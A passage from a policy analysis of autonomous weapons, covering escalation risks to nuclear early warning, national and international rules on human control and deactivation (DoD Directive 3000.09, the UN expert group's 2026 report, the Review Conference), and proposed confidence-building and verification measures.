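Autonomous weapons can leave a leader less time to decide on a nuclear response, even if they carry no nuclear warheads and have no connection to nuclear command. If an attack destroys an early-warning radar, the country loses its second check on satellite warnings and has to trust the satellites alone or wait for the explosions. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and a year later Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among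 the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. But people planned both operations, and Russia was not expecting an American first strike at the time. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a swarm that destroyed several warning radars within minutes could look like preparation for a first strike, even if its owner only wanted to open a path for ordinary aircraft. The escalation would be inadvertent, and the swarm's supervisor would see no reason to abort the attack.

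Designers could leave the signals and locations of warning radars out of a weapon's list of targets. This works even if the weapon has no communications link, but someone has to know which radars to exclude. A radar that watches for both aircraft and missiles may be on both sides' lists for different reasons.

A country whose nuclear forces are hard to find has less reason to launch them early in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that AI able to track these forces could make countries doubt their ability to retaliate after an attack, and could set off an arms race. Mobile missile launchers and submarines are most at risk. A government that thought uncrewed vessels were following its submarines might launch earlier, even if the vessels were unarmed. How well such tracking would work across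 an ocean is unknown.

### Commitments to human control in late 2026

The United States made its clearest commitment in the 2022 review, which promises to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise that year. The word "informing" extends the American commitment to warning and advice, but the review leaves unclear whether an officer who merely reads out a machine's conclusion would meet it.

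In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The statement is political and provides for no inspections, and it concerns the decision more than the warnings that inform it. Still, the endorsement is notable because the two rivals agree on little else about nuclear weapons.

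The U.S. Congress put a related policy into law the following month. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers carrying out a president's decision but not informing it. It also sets no penalty.

One explicit ban seems to have lapsed. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied a national security memorandum on AI called NSM-25, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from the same informing and executing actions. On 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable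 but does not mention nuclear weapons. It also orders a classified annex, which may or may not restore the ban.

The rescission does not authorise anyone to hand launch decisions to software. Section 1638 remains law because a memorandum cannot repeal it. The 2022 review came two years before NSM-25, so it hardly counts as guidance associated with it, and the rescinding memorandum does not withdraw the statement made in Lima. But a president can replace the review's policy at any time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported in August on new nuclear guidance, and it is unclear whether the new guidance keeps the 2022 sentence.

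Agreement on anything more detailed will be difficult. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless argues that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues.

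None of these commitments sets a minimum decision time or requires a second sensor, so a president with one merged display and two minutes to decide would satisfy them all. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One could be a rule that nobody may present a warning to a leader as confirmed until two sensors, each with its own processing software, agree. That check would fit within the half-hour flight of a land-based missile, but a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive before the check was complete.

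## What law and policy require

Governments' nuclear commitments address who decides to attack. The oldest binding rules on stopping conventional weapons cover mines and torpedoes that nobody controls any longer, and rely on those weapons becoming harmless automatically.

### Mines and torpedoes

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, and many broke loose and drifted. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people on fishing and coastal boats.

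The conference adopted a convention that still applies. It requires a free-floating mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. States must also announce, as soon as military needs allow, the location of minefields they no longer watch.

These rules work without a radio link, but they don't protect a ship that a torpedo hits by mistake. A loitering munition that has searched for an hour without finding a target resembles a torpedo that missed, but the convention covers only naval mines and torpedoes.

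Amended Protocol II of 1996 sets more exact limits for land mines. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, and it binds the United States, Russia and China. When a force scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs down. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

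Under the two limits, if 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only one of those 100. If the two mechanisms fail independently, testers can check each one separately, which takes far fewer trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a single mechanism fails no more than one time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing the same for a 1-in-10 limit takes about 29, and for a 1-in-100 limit about 299.

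A 30-day limit would be useless for a drone that flies for 40 minutes. But the protocol shows that the major military powers have accepted a time limit and a maximum failure rate for weapons that act without an operator, in a forum where any of them could have blocked it.

### Does the duty to cancel an attack require a way to cancel it?

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers the duty binding on them too, as customary law.

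One view is that this duty implies another, to build weapons that someone can stop. By choosing to leave out the radio, a state makes it impossible to obey Article 57 after launch. The same article requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. If two munitions differ only in a cheap receiver, it is hard to argue that picking the one without it was a precaution. Without this second duty, the law would also give armies an incentive to build weapons they can't stop. An officer who can watch a drone and abort its attack has a duty to do so when something goes wrong, while an officer whose drone has no link can plead that no problem became apparent.

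The opposing view is that a weapon can be lawful even if nobody can recall it. Nobody can cancel an artillery shell in flight, and no court treats shells as unlawful for that reason. Article 57 applies when a problem "becomes apparent", which presupposes that somebody can still learn of the problem and act. At the last session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states debated wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds, too few for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct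 control over the weapon itself, but it held that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack.

This second view seems the better reading of the existing law, because the first would outlaw most of what armies fire. But it does not excuse a munition that searches for hours. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a target drives through an area once every three hours on average. The chance of such a vehicle entering the area is about 0.4 percent during a shell's 40-second flight, and about 95 percent during the nine hours that a loitering munition might stay. If the commander can't call the munition off, he or she can lawfully control its effects only by narrowing the area, the time or the list of targets before launch.

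### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version limited only the time. Because the 2023 version also limits the area, Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

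The choice between terminating an engagement and asking the operator for input matters most when the enemy is jamming communications. A drone that reaches the edge of its permitted area and can't contact its operator has to stop. The directive does not require that anyone be able to stop it earlier. It also sets no numerical limits on time or area, so a nine-hour search over a whole province would comply if the commander had intended that.

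Other passages come closer to requiring an abort function. Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This plainly means that a gun on a ship needs a way to be switched off, but it is less clear what it means for an expendable munition, because an army could say that it meets the principle by withdrawing the whole model from service after one munition malfunctions.

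The directive also softened the requirement for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behave as intended and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects rather than people are exempt. Under the 2012 policy, the exempt weapons had to be in the same place as the people they protected, so somebody could walk over and shut one down by hand. Since 2023 they may be elsewhere on a network, in which case the crew depends on the network link to stop them.

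All of this is policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive. A U.S. congressional provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would legally require the secretary of defense to give notice of waivers.

### The revision of 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. It may have issued one without making it public, so it is unclear which rules American commanders now follow.

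The memorandum indicates some of what a revision has to contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as people being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. This would be stricter than the 2023 directive if it applied to every munition in flight, because nobody can monitor a drone without a communications link. It would require little more than fixing the software between missions if it applied to a type of weapon over its years of service. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a secret stop switch. That seems sensible, since the switch would give an enemy another channel to attack.

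The same document calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which worried some members of Congress. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out that the existing directive limits weapons geographically and allows for termination, and asked how a rushed update would preserve such safeguards. He also warned that an adversary might trick an American weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians so that the ally closes its bases to American forces, a danger that most discussions of accidents leave out.

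The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the directive in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. As described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require that:

- operators can supervise a weapon and receive adequate data from it;
- the weapon includes methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
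- the weapon records the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Read strictly, the first two requirements would rule out a weapon that works without a communications link, such as a fire-and-forget radar-hunting munition. The committee may not have meant that, since the same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The repository would be useful whatever Congress decides about the rest of the draft, because it is easy to lose track of near misses such as the 2003 incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but killed nobody.

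The House committee's version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more freedom than the Senate text does. Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would get through Congress. He also noted that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work against a determined enemy, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field more autonomous weapons. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,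 2026) reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but that, according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The memo's wording of the approved mission covers building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention supervision. Still, a single command could give every American drone the same abort procedure and the same rule for a lost link more easily than scattered drone programmes could. The memo includes a request for the armed services to create career fields for robotics, and trained specialists would help too, because the Patriot crews' problems often resulted from their training.

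### What the UN experts wrote about deactivation

Under the 18 December 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon can comply by accepting a stop order, carrying a built-in mechanism, or both. A munition that no one can contact therefore complies if it has a timer, even one that runs for nine hours. The draft sets no limit on how long the timer may run or how often it may fail, and it doesn't define how soon a deactivation must take effect to be "timely". The 1907 convention, by contrast, specified one hour. If "self-deactivation" means what it does in the protocol on land mines, where a battery that runs down is enough, almost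 any electric drone might qualify without any design changes.

The looser wording is defensible. A timer works even when communications are jammed, while a stop order can take effect sooner, so neither fully replaces the other. Requiring both would be safer, but it would outlaw every weapon designed to work in radio silence, and states that own such weapons would have blocked it. A compromise might require a timer on every weapon and an abort function on any that flies for longer than, say, ten minutes.

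The clause was still under discussion in the group's last session. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on the chair's proposed revisions, asked states to retain "the ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system". That wording is the organisation's paraphrase, so it doesn't show whether the clause still contained "and/or".

The deactivation clause probably survived in some form in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, but the December wording may not be the agreed one. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two full drafts between the December text and the adopted one, as well as a revised rolling text and further suggestions from the chair. Presenting the report a week later, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that it specifies how people exercise control and judgement and lists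 measures for this, but he did not mention deactivation by name. At the same meeting, part of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

Several related provisions certainly changed:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
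|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | States should limit how many a weapon can carry out alone | Gone from the chair's text by the last session, where the ICRC and others asked for it back |
| Targets | Military objects only | Gone by July; the ICRC wanted a stricter version |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
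| What counts as autonomous | Can identify, select and engage a target without intervention | Is "capable of" doing so, whatever its intended use |

The limit on the number of engagements matters most for escalation because it is one of the measures that could end a runaway exchange. Delegations that left it out may have thought that limits on the "scale" of an operation already covered it. The ICRC replied that specifying the number of engagements made the vague term "scale" concrete.

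The chair explained in a United Nations transcript of 3 September that he dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Brazil, Cuba, Chile and New Zealand regretted its removal.

The earlier draft left open whether a weapon still counts if an operator is watching, ready to press a stop button. The change in the last row helps answer this. According to the United Nations, the chair stated for the record hours before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore count even while an operator fires it by hand. He also explained a "specific group of targets" as one that people have picked out themselves, much as the American directive does. Türkiye responded that references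 to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. States agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open treaty negotiations failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

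The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a majority is not enough. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its parties.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, that human control is important, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, a state could decide that choosing the launch area is enough control. Activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, though neither had blocked the experts' report in September.

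China's position is less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, after telling the experts that the last draft still didn't address some of its concerns, a United Nations transcript shows. A working paper that China submitted in 2018 listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A ban on weapons with all five would cover very little, because adding a stop button would exempt a weapon, but it would give designers a reason to add one. China's definition is close to the opposite of the chair's approach, under which a weapon with a stop button still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

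The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027 and two additions to the text. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. If software approved the bus as a target while it carried soldiers, that approval would be wrong once the bus returned to civilian use.

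Both proposals partly make up for a missing abort function. A soldier can surrender or be wounded seconds before a strike, and a bus can change its use, but a tank remains a military target. Limiting a weapon to tanks therefore removes many of the situations in which someone would need to call it off, and this works even when the communication link fails. Some of those situations remain, because civilians can still walk past a tank. States that want to use drones against infantry, as both sides do in Ukraine, are unlikely to accept the ban on targeting people.

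The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A treaty without them could still discourage sales and set a standard for other armies. But it would do little about two rival swarms reacting to each other, because the countries most likely to field them would be outside it.

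### Agreements about incidents

Rivals who won't give up a weapon may still agree on rules for operating it. In 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their ships had to keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Both sides also had to announce dangerous exercises three to five days ahead, and officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement didn't limit weapons or end every confrontation. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, but nobody fired.

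Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security. They also suggested other confidence-building measures, such as marking these systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

In the earlier example of two swarms, a drone that strayed within 1 km of the other side could set off a chain of automatic responses. If both governments agreed to keep their drones 3 km apart, a gust of wind would have to push one 2 km off course to trigger that chain. The main advantage of such an agreement is that each side could check the distance on its own radar, so neither would have to reveal its software. This makes it more practical than a limit on what the software may decide.

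An agreement to keep two countries' autonomous drones 3 km apart would have weaknesses that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not have. A captain can tell a clumsy manoeuvre from a threat, but software needs an exact threshold, and an opponent who knows the threshold can stay just outside it. A government might also blame every violation on a malfunction, though yearly meetings could help with that because repeated claims would become hard to believe. The agreement would work only in peacetime and crises, since countries at war would not keep their drones that far apart.

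Hotlines start to help only after the first exchange of fire. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders could not settle anything by phone during a five-minute automated skirmish, but a call afterwards could prevent a second skirmish if one side can say that its weapons malfunctioned and that it has grounded the rest. The other side also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

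Governments already have to give notice of some weapons, and could do the same for autonomous ones. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires notice of abandoned minefields, and since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce test launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. For autonomous weapons, a government could declare in peacetime which types carry a timer and how long it runs. If it then lost contact with an armed submersible just before a ceasefire, it could refer to that declaration and tell the other side that the vessel will disarm in three days and which waters to avoid until then. Governments will rarely want to reveal where their submersibles are during a war, but one that wants a ceasefire to last has good reason to do so.

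### Checking a limit written in software

That message would be more useful if the other side could verify the timer, but verification is the hardest part of any agreement about autonomous weapons. As with the alarm settings that worried Schelling, an inspector can't see a drone's rules by looking at it, and a technician can change them with an update after the inspector has left. Showing the inspector the code would expose its weaknesses to a potential enemy. The "capable of" wording in the UN text avoids the need to guess a weapon's purpose, but an inspector would still have to find out what the weapon can do.

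Hardware is easier to check than software, because an inspector can see whether a munition has an antenna, measure its fuel tank, or pick 30 timers at random and run them. This favours rules like the one for land mines, which requires a separate mechanism and sets a maximum failure rate. It also favours keeping the abort circuit separate from the learned software, so that an inspector could test the circuit without seeing the rest.

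Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states could prove after an attack that a human had controlled it. For each attack, the force would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and would promptly give an international body a hash of the record, a short string of characters computed from it. The hash would reveal nothing secret. If somebody later suspected that a machine had acted alone, the state would have to produce the record, and anyone could recompute the hash to check whether the record had changed.

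The method proves that nobody altered the record afterwards, but the record could have been false from the start. A state could also deny that a particular drone was its own. The method works much better for weapons that need a person's approval than for those that don't, because a drone without a communications link leaves its last records in the wreckage, usually on the enemy's side of the front.
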